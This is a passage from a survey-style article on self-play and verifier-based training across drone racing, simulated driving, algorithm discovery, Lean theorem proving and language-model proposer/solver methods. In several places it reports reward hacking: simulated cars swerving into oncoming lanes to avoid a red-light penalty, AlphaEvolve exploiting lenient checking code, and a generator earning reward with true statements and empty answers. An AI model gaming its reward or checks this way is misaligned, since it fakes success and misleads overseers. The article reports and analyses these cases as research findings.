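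Systems that rely on onboard cameras have developed separately. *MonoRace* (2026) describes a camera-based system for an April 2025 competition in Abu Dhabi with a $1 million prize pool. *SkyDreamer* (2025) points out that several earlier programs that learned to fly directly from images received computer-generated images even during real flights, so only the physics had to transfer from simulation, not the appearance of the track.

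Robots had already competed in football and small-scale car racing, but Geles and colleagues note that these contests were slow or had only two players. In the drone results, no league-trained policy using only onboard cameras has beaten champions in a crowded race.

### Self-play driving

The largest test of self-play in driving used Gigaflow, a simulator that Apple researchers built. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving, equivalent to about 9,500 years. Training took under ten days on one machine with eight GPUs. The researchers report a cost of under $5 per million km, or less than about $8,000 for the full run.

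One network controls every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian in a simulated town, up to 150 at a time, so this is self-play in the strict sense. The reward covers reaching a destination, avoiding collisions, staying in lane, obeying signals and driving smoothly. The simulator gives each copy of the network different random weights for these goals, hidden from the other copies, so that they don't all drive alike.

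Sisask and colleagues used a similar reward. A driver gains 0.25 for reaching a waypoint and loses C × (1 + 0.1v) for hitting another vehicle at v metres per second, where C is random. At 10 m/s, a careful driver with C = 0.9 loses 1.8, while a reckless one with C = 0.1 loses 0.2 and so would accept the collision to reach the waypoint. The other copies have to learn to drive safely around the reckless driver.

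Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one policy on three benchmarks without training it on any of them. CARLA has long routes with staged hazards, while nuPlan and Waymax use short scenes based on recorded traffic. The policy beat the best previous programs on all three, even though those were specialized and some were carefully designed by hand. In Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The team judged that the policy was at fault in five of these and could have avoided them. They attributed most of the others to scenes that began with a collision or to simulated traffic that behaved badly.

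In a separate test, the policy averaged over 3 million km between incidents. Human drivers in the United States average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, but the figures aren't comparable because every simulated driver was a copy of the same policy, set to put safety first, and the team had reduced the random disturbances used in training.

The team did not test the policy on a road. They also left out most of perception, so the policy received a list of nearby vehicles' sizes, positions and speeds instead of camera images. *Pictura* (2026) notes that onboard sensors can hardly supply such information.

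### From Gigaflow towards the road

Sisask and colleagues tried to build a similar driver for the Estonian city of Tartu, training it on a detailed map with 436 km of lanes. In their better-known failure, the simulator penalised cars for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. Some cars avoided the penalty by swerving round the line into the oncoming lane.

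This accounted for 16% of the red-light violations they inspected in CARLA. In the rest, the light had turned red after the car crossed the line, which CARLA counts as a violation and their simulator did not. On one set of CARLA routes, their two policies scored 29 and 30, compared with 93 for Gigaflow's. The comparison is weak evidence about self-play itself, because their networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and trained on 57 and 630 years of driving. One of their policies hit other vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow's did.

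Even a policy that never exploits flaws in its reward may not drive as people expect. *SPACeR* (2025) names this as one of the main obstacles to using self-play drivers on real roads. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) addressed it with a penalty like the one in Diplodocus, applied when the policy departed from the behavior of a small network trained to imitate recorded drivers. The table shows the results in recorded human traffic.

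| Training | Human driving used | Collisions at fault | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 16.8% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| Self-play | none | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with the penalty | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with the penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with the penalty | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Adding thirty minutes of human driving data to self-play cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and more data made little further difference. Imitation alone was nearly useless with so little data, so self-play must have supplied most of the skill. The resulting policy left the road more often than one trained by self-play alone. The other cars in the test were recordings that couldn't react, so the test doesn't show how people would respond to the policy's driving.

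In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) worked on the missing perception. Training a large image-based network directly by self-play would have needed too much computing, so they first trained a small policy on exact positions. They then had a larger network imitate it using only simple pictures that show cars as boxes. Finally, they adapted the network's image-processing part to real camera data, leaving its driving decisions unchanged.

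The resulting system, which was trained without copying any human driving, scored 38.5 out of 100 in a photorealistic simulator. The best rival trained on human driving scored 38.1, so the two were roughly tied, and both scores were low.

Other researchers are making the simulated traffic more realistic. *SHRED* (2026) uses different motion models for cars, cyclists and pedestrians, whereas Gigaflow used a vehicle model even for pedestrians.

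### What deployed systems train on

These driving studies used simulators and recorded data, not cars on public roads. In June 2026, Rowe et al. and Cornelisse et al. both described imitating human drivers as the dominant way to train driving models. Companies disclose little about what their own fleets train on, so these descriptions are only indirect evidence about commercial cars. Developers commonly keep hand-written checks that can reject a network's plan or make the car brake.

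Driving systems have moved away from hand-written rules, but mostly towards imitating recorded human driving. With imitation, a small steering error can put the car in a position that human drivers rarely get into. The network has few examples to follow there, so it is likely to make a larger error. Some developers add reinforcement learning in a simulator after imitation to teach the network to recover.

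The use of learning varies more among robots. Geles and colleagues write that learned systems for single robots have reached practical use, while fast coordination between robots remains largely confined to simulation. Walking robots can learn almost entirely in simulation, but robot arms that handle many kinds of objects often learn from demonstrations in which a person guides the arm by remote control.

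### Which physical tasks simulate well

Drone racing suits simulation because the frame is nearly rigid, a race lasts under 20 seconds, and a computer can easily check whether the drone passed each gate. If a simulator gets the drone's acceleration wrong by 0.1 m/s², the predicted position is off by 5 cm after one second and by more than 14 metres after 17. A policy that uses the drone's current position to correct its course many times a second can remove most of this error before it builds up.

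Such corrections help less when the result depends on a single contact. A gripped object can stick, slip or come loose, and soft materials change shape when pressed. Simulators usually reduce computation by treating contact as a few points with simplified friction. A robot that learns to fold cloth or pick fruit in such a simulator may rely on a grip that fails on the real object.

Crowds are hard to simulate because nobody has equations for what people will do. Simulated pedestrians usually follow preset paths or react in a few simple ways, and a policy can learn to exploit them. Self-play replaces them with copies of the policy, which react intelligently but not necessarily as people would.

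Rare accidents are hard to simulate for a different reason: a simulator can produce only the kinds of accident that its simulated world allows. A car would have to drive about 2.5 million km without a crash to show with 95% confidence that it crashes less often than once per 829,000 km. Gigaflow could simulate that distance for less than $13, but the test would not include a mattress falling off a lorry, for example, unless someone had thought to add it.

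## Algorithms and mathematical proofs, 2022–2026

Mathematics and programming have no simulation gap, because a proof or an algorithm on a computer is the real thing rather than a model. They also have no opponent, so since 2022 researchers have applied game-learning methods by turning problems into one-player games scored by an automatic checker. The resulting systems have discovered new algorithms and found proofs for Olympiad problems, but none of those described here uses self-play in the strict sense.

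### Matrix multiplication as a game

To turn a problem into a game, researchers have to define the game's state, its moves, when it ends and how to score it. Matrix multiplication is a good example because the full definition of the game fits on a page.

A matrix is a grid of numbers. Take one with rows (a, b) and (c, d) and another with rows (e, f) and (g, h). Their product has four entries:

top left = ae + bg, top right = af + bh

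bottom left = ce + dg, bottom right = cf + dh

This standard method takes eight multiplications. In 1969, the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

m₁ = (a + d)(e + h)

m₂ = (c + d)e

m₃ = a(f − h)

m₄ = d(g − e)

m₅ = (a + b)h

m₆ = (c − a)(e + f)

m₇ = (b − d)(g + h)

The top left entry is m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇, the top right is m₃ + m₅, the bottom left is m₂ + m₄, and the bottom right is m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆. For example, if the first matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and the second has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the products m₁ to m₇ are 65, 35, −2, 8, 24, 22 and −30. The top left entry is then 65 + 8 − 24 − 30 = 19, the same as 1 × 5 + 2 × 7.

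Strassen's method needs more additions, but it also works when the entries are themselves matrices. A program can therefore split a large matrix into quarters, split those into quarters, and so on, saving an eighth of the multiplications at each level. Multiplying two 1,024×1,024 matrices this way takes 282 million multiplications instead of 1.07 billion.

*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) turned the search for these algorithms into a game called TensorGame.

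- The state is a table of unfinished work. It has a cell for every combination of an entry from the first matrix, an entry from the second and an entry of the product. For 2×2 matrices it has 64 cells. Eight of them start at 1, such as the one for adding ae to the top left, and the rest at 0.
- A move is one multiplication. The player picks a combination **u** of entries from the first matrix, a combination **v** from the second, and a list **w** of the places to add the result. The program then subtracts the move from the table: Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ − **u** ⊗ **v** ⊗ **w**, where ⊗ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the next.
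- The game ends when every cell is 0 or the player runs out of moves.
- Each move costs one point, so the standard method scores −8 and Strassen's scores −7.

An empty table guarantees that the algorithm is correct for all matrices, so no separate check is needed. Playing Strassen's moves in order shows why the game is hard.

| Moves played | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
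| Non-zero cells, standard method | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Non-zero cells, Strassen | 8 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | |

Strassen's first move clears two cells but fills six others, which later moves have to cancel. Up to the sixth move, a hand-written evaluation that counted unfinished cells would rate the standard method higher. A good player has to recognise that a table with more unfinished cells can need fewer moves to finish.

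A player who runs out of moves gets a penalty based on how many more multiplications would certainly be enough to finish, so failed games still get graded scores. Suppose a game stops after Strassen's fourth move. The remaining table splits into two multiplications for the top left and one each for the top right and bottom right, so the penalty is 4 and the score is −8.

### What AlphaTensor found

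AlphaTensor, the DeepMind program that plays TensorGame, learns much as AlphaZero did. In most of the interesting cases it has more than 10¹² possible moves at each step, so its tree search covers only moves that its neural network generates.

Fawzi and colleagues gave the network two kinds of help that didn't depend on human algorithms. Adding up random moves to make a table is easier than breaking a table down into moves, so they generated five million tables with known solutions for the network to imitate. They also rewrote each target table in about 100,000 equivalent forms. A short solution to any of them converts back into a solution to the original, and the different forms kept the practice games varied. Training took a week, with 1,600 TPU workers playing the games.

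AlphaTensor rediscovered Strassen's method and matched or beat the best known result for every size it tried, up to 5×5. It cut the number of multiplications needed to multiply a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 one from 80 to 76. For 4×4 matrices, it needed 47 multiplications instead of the 49 required by applying Strassen's method twice, but only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. When Fawzi and colleagues changed the score to include running time on a particular chip, it also found methods that ran faster than Strassen's on that chip. An article in Communications of the ACM still described the results as more theoretical than practical.

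Within days of AlphaTensor's publication, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer beat its record for 5×5 matrices modulo 2, using 95 multiplications instead of 96. They found the improvement with a search method that didn't use a neural network. Other kinds of search remain competitive, so matrix multiplication has not shifted to learned systems the way Go has.

Fawzi and colleagues call AlphaTensor's practice "self-play games", but with no second player it is learning from checked attempts.

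### AlphaDev and AlphaEvolve

In 2023, Daniel Mankowitz and colleagues at DeepMind applied the same approach to sorting in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*. Their program, AlphaDev, builds a routine one processor instruction at a time. The state is the routine so far and its effect on the processor's memory. The score depends on whether the routine sorts test inputs correctly and how fast it runs. Three different numbers have only six possible orders, so tests of a very short routine can cover every case.

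AlphaDev sorted three items with 17 instructions, one fewer than the human-written benchmark, and five items with 42 instead of 46. The developers of a widely used C++ library adopted its routines. Larger sorting programs call these short routines many times, but the new versions made sorting long lists only about 1.7% faster. Cassio Neri soon disputed the three-item record in a note titled *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*.

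AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025, uses a language model to propose changes to a program. An automatic evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the best versions go into the prompts for the next round. AlphaEvolve has no game-playing network, and its language model's weights stay fixed throughout, so it searches for better programs but doesn't learn from its attempts the way AlphaTensor does.

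AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method, and it isn't limited to arithmetic modulo 2. Other researchers soon adapted it to work without complex numbers. Critics pointed out that a method Abraham Waksman published in 1970 needs only 46, but it assumes that xy = yx. This is generally false for matrices, so a program can't apply Waksman's method repeatedly to blocks of a larger matrix. DeepMind reported that, on about 50 other mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

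AlphaEvolve's evaluators had to be written carefully. When the mathematician Terence Tao and colleagues tried the system on 67 problems in 2025, they found it very good at exploiting loopholes in the checking code, such as generous rounding.

### Opponents and proof checkers

In TensorGame and AlphaDev's sorting game, an attempt can fail by a little or a lot, but a proof checker rejects a proof with one gap just as it rejects nonsense. Educating Silicon's *Where is the world rich in feedback?* calls this kind of checker a yes/no oracle and contrasts it with self-play, where any result other than a draw shows which player is better.

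Suppose a learner solves a task once in 10,000 attempts on average. With the checker, it has a 37% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰) of having no successes after 10,000 attempts, and it needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one. If it instead played 10,000 games without draws against an equal opponent, it would win about half and could learn from all of them.

Information theory measures the difference. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, its result carries on average

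H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. For an even game, p is ½ and H is 1 bit. For the hard task, p is 0.0001 and H is about 0.0015 bits. The 10,000 games therefore carry 10,000 bits, and the 10,000 attempts about 15. Even those few bits come almost entirely from the rare successes.

Easier tasks can help a learner solve a hard one. Suppose the hard task takes four ideas, and the learner finds each one in a tenth of its attempts. The checker accepts only an attempt that contains all four, which happens once in 10,000 attempts. If someone poses four smaller tasks that need one idea each, the learner solves each after about ten attempts, or 40 in total. This assumes that the learner remembers an idea after one success and that someone knows how to divide the task.

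### Proofs in Lean

AlphaProof, another DeepMind program, needed a huge supply of such tasks. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe the program in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*.

The state consists of the current assumptions and the goals left to prove. A move is a tactic, a short command that advances the proof. For example, a proof of "if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true" can start with a tactic that assumes P and Q. A second tactic splits the goal into proving Q and proving P, and each part then takes one more tactic. The game ends when no goals remain or the computing budget runs out.

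AlphaProof loses one point for each tactic, which favours short proofs. When a goal splits, it counts only the longest branch, so this proof scores −3 even though it uses four tactics. This rule encourages the program to split a problem into parts of similar difficulty. Lean immediately rejects illegal tactics, just as the rules of chess forbid illegal moves, but a legal tactic may not lead to a proof.

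AlphaProof uses a network with three billion parameters to suggest tactics and estimate how many more the proof needs, and it explores them with a tree search like AlphaZero's. Because a proof has no opponent, AlphaProof doesn't have to commit to a step before searching further, as a chess program must commit to a move before seeing the reply. It can keep expanding a single tree until it finds a proof or uses up its search budget.

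AlphaProof first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, rather than starting from random play. It then trained on 300,000 examples of tactics from human-written proofs in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. In the main stage of training, human proofs made up a tenth of the data, and AlphaProof's own successful attempts made up the rest.

### Eighty million practice problems

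Every game of Go starts from the same empty board, and self-play produces all the other positions. Mathematics has no such starting position, so someone has to supply the problems, and people had written far too few for training in the formal proof language Lean.

DeepMind's researchers trained a Gemini language model to translate problems from ordinary language.

1. Experts translated about 2,500 problems by hand and explained their reasoning for about 50.
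2. Gemini wrote explanations for more of the translations, which gave about 7,000 training examples.
3. The trained model then translated problems for which a correct Lean version already existed. A quick version of AlphaProof tried to prove that the new translation was equivalent to the correct one. Successful translations joined the training examples, which grew to about 70,000.
4. The model turned about a million problems into 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each.

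Many of these translations were wrong. The model's single best attempt was correct for 60% of 50 Olympiad problems, but for only a third of the problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. These errors hardly mattered for training, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove, and Lean checks either result.

A scheduling program chose which statements AlphaProof attempted. It favoured new statements and those that AlphaProof had solved on some recent attempts but not others, and it gave more computing time to those AlphaProof kept failing to solve. Pollack and Blair's backgammon networks needed no scheduler to get practice of this difficulty, because they played their current champion. AlphaProof threw away failed attempts, so it learned nothing from a statement until it had proved or disproved it once.

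DeepMind used about 100,000 TPU-days to translate the practice problems, more than the roughly 80,000 it used for the main training.

### Variants of a hard problem

When a long search fails to solve a problem, AlphaProof runs the same training loop again on that problem and variants of it. A Gemini model writes the variants after it is given some of 791 examples of how a mathematician might vary a problem, by simplifying it, generalising it, proposing an intermediate step or looking for an analogy. Promising variants serve as the starting point for more, for up to 15 rounds, producing hundreds of thousands of variants for each problem.

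Hubert and colleagues tested each level of effort on 258 past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, and 189 from the Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates. They left out Olympiad geometry, which Lean's library did not yet cover well.

| Computing per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
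| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Practice on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Practice on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The result in the last row took a thousand times as much computing as the one in the second row and is about 15 percentage points higher on both sets. The best earlier system had solved 5.3% of the Putnam problems. With practice on variants, AlphaProof solved over 70% of the Olympiad problems in algebra and number theory but only 20% in combinatorics, where the translation model was also weakest. Poorer practice material may partly explain the gap, but combinatorics problems may also be harder to prove in Lean.

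### The 2024 Olympiad

Google DeepMind (2024) announced AlphaProof in July 2024, after testing it on that year's Olympiad problems. The researchers had frozen the system before the problems came out. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand, and one was so awkward to translate that their first attempts took more than a day.

Four of the problems required an answer as well as a proof, such as "find all functions that…". A Gemini model generated 500 candidate answers to each, and AlphaProof tried to disprove them. It eliminated 99% of the wrong candidates for the first problem, 98% for the second, and 7% for the sixth.

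AlphaProof then proved both algebra problems and the number theory problem, including the sixth problem, which only five human contestants had solved. It solved neither combinatorics problem. Each proof took two to three days of practice on variants of the problem, while human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours for all six problems. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, which brought the total to 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

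A year later, an experimental OpenAI language model scored 35 points on the 2025 problems, enough for gold, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. It worked within the contest's time limits and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without Lean or any other tool. Three former Olympiad medallists graded them for OpenAI. A system can therefore write Olympiad-level proofs without a formal checker while it works, but someone has to read them. Tao had said a month earlier that no one could hire enough people to grade such proofs for training, and OpenAI did not explain how it had dealt with this problem.

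### Formal proof in 2026

By 2026, formal proof systems had moved from contest problems to research. The start-up Axiom pairs proofs written for human readers with Lean versions from its system, AxiomProver, and some of these proofs have appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Ken Ono, Axiom's founding mathematician, told Axios that the system had sometimes gone from an open problem to a complete, machine-checked proof in about 24 hours (*AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals*, 2026).

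AlphaProof searches for proofs inside Lean, whereas OpenAI's general-purpose models work out an argument in ordinary language and then translate it into Lean. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten results that an internal version of its Astra model found and then formalised in Lean. OpenAI estimates that finding all ten solutions used about $2,000 worth of computing at its public prices. Quartz (2026) reports that the Lean files never use "sorry", the word that marks an unproved step. OpenAI's announcement doesn't describe the model's training, so it is unclear how much of this ability came from checked attempts and how much from human mathematics.

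In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. The company said its model took 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

### The October 2026 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems. The average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Nearly every result came from one agent answering one prompt, according to Scientific American, as cited in The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math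 results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

About 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each family has one main result, about 156 have a computer-checked proof and about 216 do not. OpenAI warned that some of the results without a Lean version might contain mistakes.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had broken an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some of the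 unformalised proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems the model had failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Without them, outsiders can't tell which kinds of problem are hard for the model.

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Epoch AI faced this problem when it built a test from 68 open problems with Lean-checked solutions. AI had translated 18 of the statements, and Epoch warned that some of these translations could be wrong. Mistranslations did little harm in AlphaProof's training, but on Epoch's test a system could get credit for proving the wrong theorem.

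A formal proof can also differ from the paper it accompanies. On the day OpenAI released the manuscripts, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge published a study showing that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't match the paper's argument. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the code supports the theorem, but mathematicians who want to learn from the written argument still have to check it themselves.

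On October 26, OpenAI announced a result concerning the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics. It has given the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it.

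## Language models, 2024–2026

Language models have shifted only partly to self-play, because they still learn most of what they know from text that people wrote. Since 2024, developers have also trained them on problems whose answers a program can check, which has greatly improved their mathematics and coding. Researchers have gone further and let models write their own practice problems or play games against copies of themselves. These experiments have improved small and medium-sized models, but all of them started with models trained on human text, and most also used human-written problems, documents or answers.

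### Learning from checked attempts

In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that had learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI disclosed little about the training, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method in detail. DeepSeek-R1-Zero began as a language model that had only learned to continue text. DeepSeek gave it mathematics problems with known answers and programming problems with tests. The model wrote out its reasoning and an answer, and a program checked the answer. This training used no examples of good reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, the model's accuracy with one attempt per problem rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

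The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts with one another. Attempt i gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

where rᵢ is its reward, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, r̄ is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose two of eight attempts are correct. Then r̄ is 0.25 and s is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, no attempt stands out and the model learns nothing from the problem.

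People supply the problems, the answers or tests, and the initial training text. AlphaZero could start with random weights because some chess games finish even when the moves are random. A network that picked at random from 100,000 tokens would have one chance in 10^50 of writing a particular ten-token answer, so it would almost never earn a reward. Training on human text first, as AlphaStar did with human replays, makes early successes common enough to learn from.

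### Faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks based on real problems in open-source software. A solution counts as correct if it passes the task's tests. Human developers had screened the tasks for fairness, but in February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%, or 16% of the whole set) had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

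A faulty test can do more damage in training than in a benchmark. If the tests require a function name that the task description never mentions, a correct solution that uses another name earns the same reward as a useless one. Training then favours guessing what the tests require. Tests can also be too lenient and reward a program that works only on the cases they cover.

### A proposer and a solver

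Researchers have tried to reduce the need for human-written problems by having one model both write tasks (as proposer) and attempt each one several times (as solver). They often call this asymmetric self-play, although in most of these methods the model learns from checked attempts.

The solver's reward is for correct answers. The proposer's reward depends on p, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Self-Play*, set it to

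1 − 2|p − ½|

The proposer earns 1 − 2 × ½ = 0 for a task that the solver always or never solves, and 1 for a task that it solves half the time. Tasks solved half the time also give GRPO its strongest signal, because the results of the solver's attempts vary the most.

The Absolute Zero Reasoner rewards its task proposer with 1 − p, where p is the solver's success rate, except that a task the solver never solves earns 0. *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adapts this rule to train a detector of false statements. *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses 1 − p without the exception.

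| Share of attempts that succeed | Test-Time Self-Play | Absolute Zero | Search Self-Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Absolute Zero rule gives the highest reward for tasks that the solver rarely solves, but a few attempts can't distinguish these from impossible ones. If the solver's true success rate on a task is 5%, eight attempts would all fail 66% of the time, and the task would then receive no reward. Search Self-Play's rule would give the highest reward for an impossible task, so the method needs a separate way to reject such tasks.

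In Absolute Zero (May 2025), the proposer writes a short Python program and an input, and the computer runs the program to get the output. The solver is given two of the three and has to work out the third. After this training, Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, gained about 10 points on average across mathematics and coding benchmarks, slightly outperforming similar models trained on tens of thousands of human-chosen problems. The gain was about 6 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 13 for a 14-billion-parameter one.

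### Checking the proposer's questions

Search Self-Play trains models to answer questions using a search engine. The proposer receives an answer, such as a person's name, searches for facts about it and writes a question with that answer. The solver sees only the question. One role gains what the other loses, so this is closer to strict self-play than Absolute Zero is.

Before a question enters training, the model has to answer it from the documents that the proposer found, without searching. Ambiguous questions can still pass this check. For example, a proposer that had found five biographies could ask "Who is the earliest-born individual?", which has a clear answer among those five people but not for a solver that can search everywhere. Lu and colleagues made it harder for such questions to pass by adding four unrelated documents. When they removed the check altogether, the average score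 fell from 60.0 to 49.5 on simple questions and from 41.6 to 36.7 on questions that need several steps.

Qwen2.5-7B-Base's average score on seven question-answering benchmarks rose from 22.3 to 48.7. The version that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions rose only from 41.5 to 49.5, so much of the base model's gain probably came from learning to follow instructions and use the search tool. Larger and more specialised models also gained less, with a 32-billion-parameter model rising from 55.1 to 58.5 and a model already trained on search tasks rising from 53.9 to 55.7.

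Both the proposer and the solver had to learn. With a fixed proposer, the instruction-following 7B model scored only 44.2, because it soon learned to answer the questions and then began to overfit. With a fixed solver, it scored 41.7, almost the same as without training. People still supplied some of the material, since the answers came from public training sets.

Hallucination Self-Play has a harder problem, because no ready-made program can check whether a document supports a statement. Its detector first learned from human-labelled examples. The generator is supposed to write false statements that the detector misses, but Yang and colleagues found that it could earn rewards by writing true ones. When the detector correctly accepted these, the reward counted them as missed falsehoods. The researchers then required each statement either to leave out the known correct answer or to mention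 a name missing from the documents. The generator learned to refuse or give empty answers, which also leave out the correct answer, so they added a penalty for those.

### Models that write whole environments

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) had models write complete practice environments instead of single questions. Each environment is a Python program that sets up a situation, responds to the solver's actions and gives the reward, so the proposer writes both the simulator and the verifier. One simple example is a game that gives the player six turns to guess a word.

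The proposer also writes a hint, which must not reveal the answer. Part of the proposer's reward is the regret, which is the solver's average reward with the hint minus its average reward without it. In one audio task, the solver averaged 0.30 without the hint and 0.65 with it, so the regret was 0.35. The regret is zero if the environment is impossible, because the hint doesn't help, or if it is easy, because the solver doesn't need the hint. The rest of the proposer's reward favours environments that the solver wins 40% to 60% of the time.

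Liu and colleagues compared SPADE with training on RLVE, a set of 400 hand-written environments with adjustable difficulty. The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks that neither method used for training.

| Base model | Before training | Hand-written environments | SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 38.9 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.8 | 53.8 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 50.2 | 53.0 | 58.3 |

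SPADE's lead over the hand-written set was largest for the largest model, although three models are too few to establish a trend. The 30B model improved by an average of 13 points on four sets of procedurally generated puzzles, which resemble the training games, but by only 3 points on the other four benchmarks, which cover competition mathematics, science and coding.

In a second experiment, the proposer wrote simulated software tools and a series of user requests. The 30B model's average on three tool-use benchmarks rose from 53.3 to 61.1. Liu and colleagues took the results of rival methods from other papers, which used different training data and test conditions, so the comparison with those methods is weaker than the one with RLVE.

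The proposer needed human writing to keep its environments varied. In the games experiment, it drew on 15,000 mathematics and science documents. On a measure where 1 means every environment is different, they scored 0.68 with the documents and 0.04 without them.

### Games against a copy

SPIRAL (2025) uses self-play in the strict sense. Two copies of a language model play noughts and crosses, a very simple form of poker and a negotiation game, and the rules determine the winner. The training is meant to improve the model's reasoning on other tasks.

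*GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) expanded SPIRAL's three games to 29. One language model invented the rules for each new game, and another wrote the code within fixed templates that kept the scoring out of its control. A model from a different family then programmed the same game from the written rules. Li and colleagues rejected any game whose two versions ever produced different results.

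In training, the learner first imitates a larger model, Qwen3-32B, that has played the games against itself. The learner then plays against a copy of itself. The table shows averages over 13 reasoning benchmarks.

| Base model | Before training | After imitating the larger model | After its own self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
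| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

Most of the improvement came from imitating the larger model, and self-play added only 0.3 to 2.8 points. When Li and colleagues ran both stages on SPIRAL's three games, Qwen3-4B-Base reached 60.6 after imitation and 62.5 after self-play. Getting better at these games is useful only to the extent that it carries over to other tasks, whereas in chess any gain in playing strength is useful.

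The first stage did not require games. Qwen3-4B-Base reached 60.8 by imitating the larger model's answers to ordinary reasoning problems, and Mistral-Nemo scored 5.8 points higher with these answers than with the games. When games were used, variety helped Qwen3-4B-Base, which reached 59.1 from 4 kinds of game and 63.5 from 23, with the same number of recorded games.

### Why training stalls

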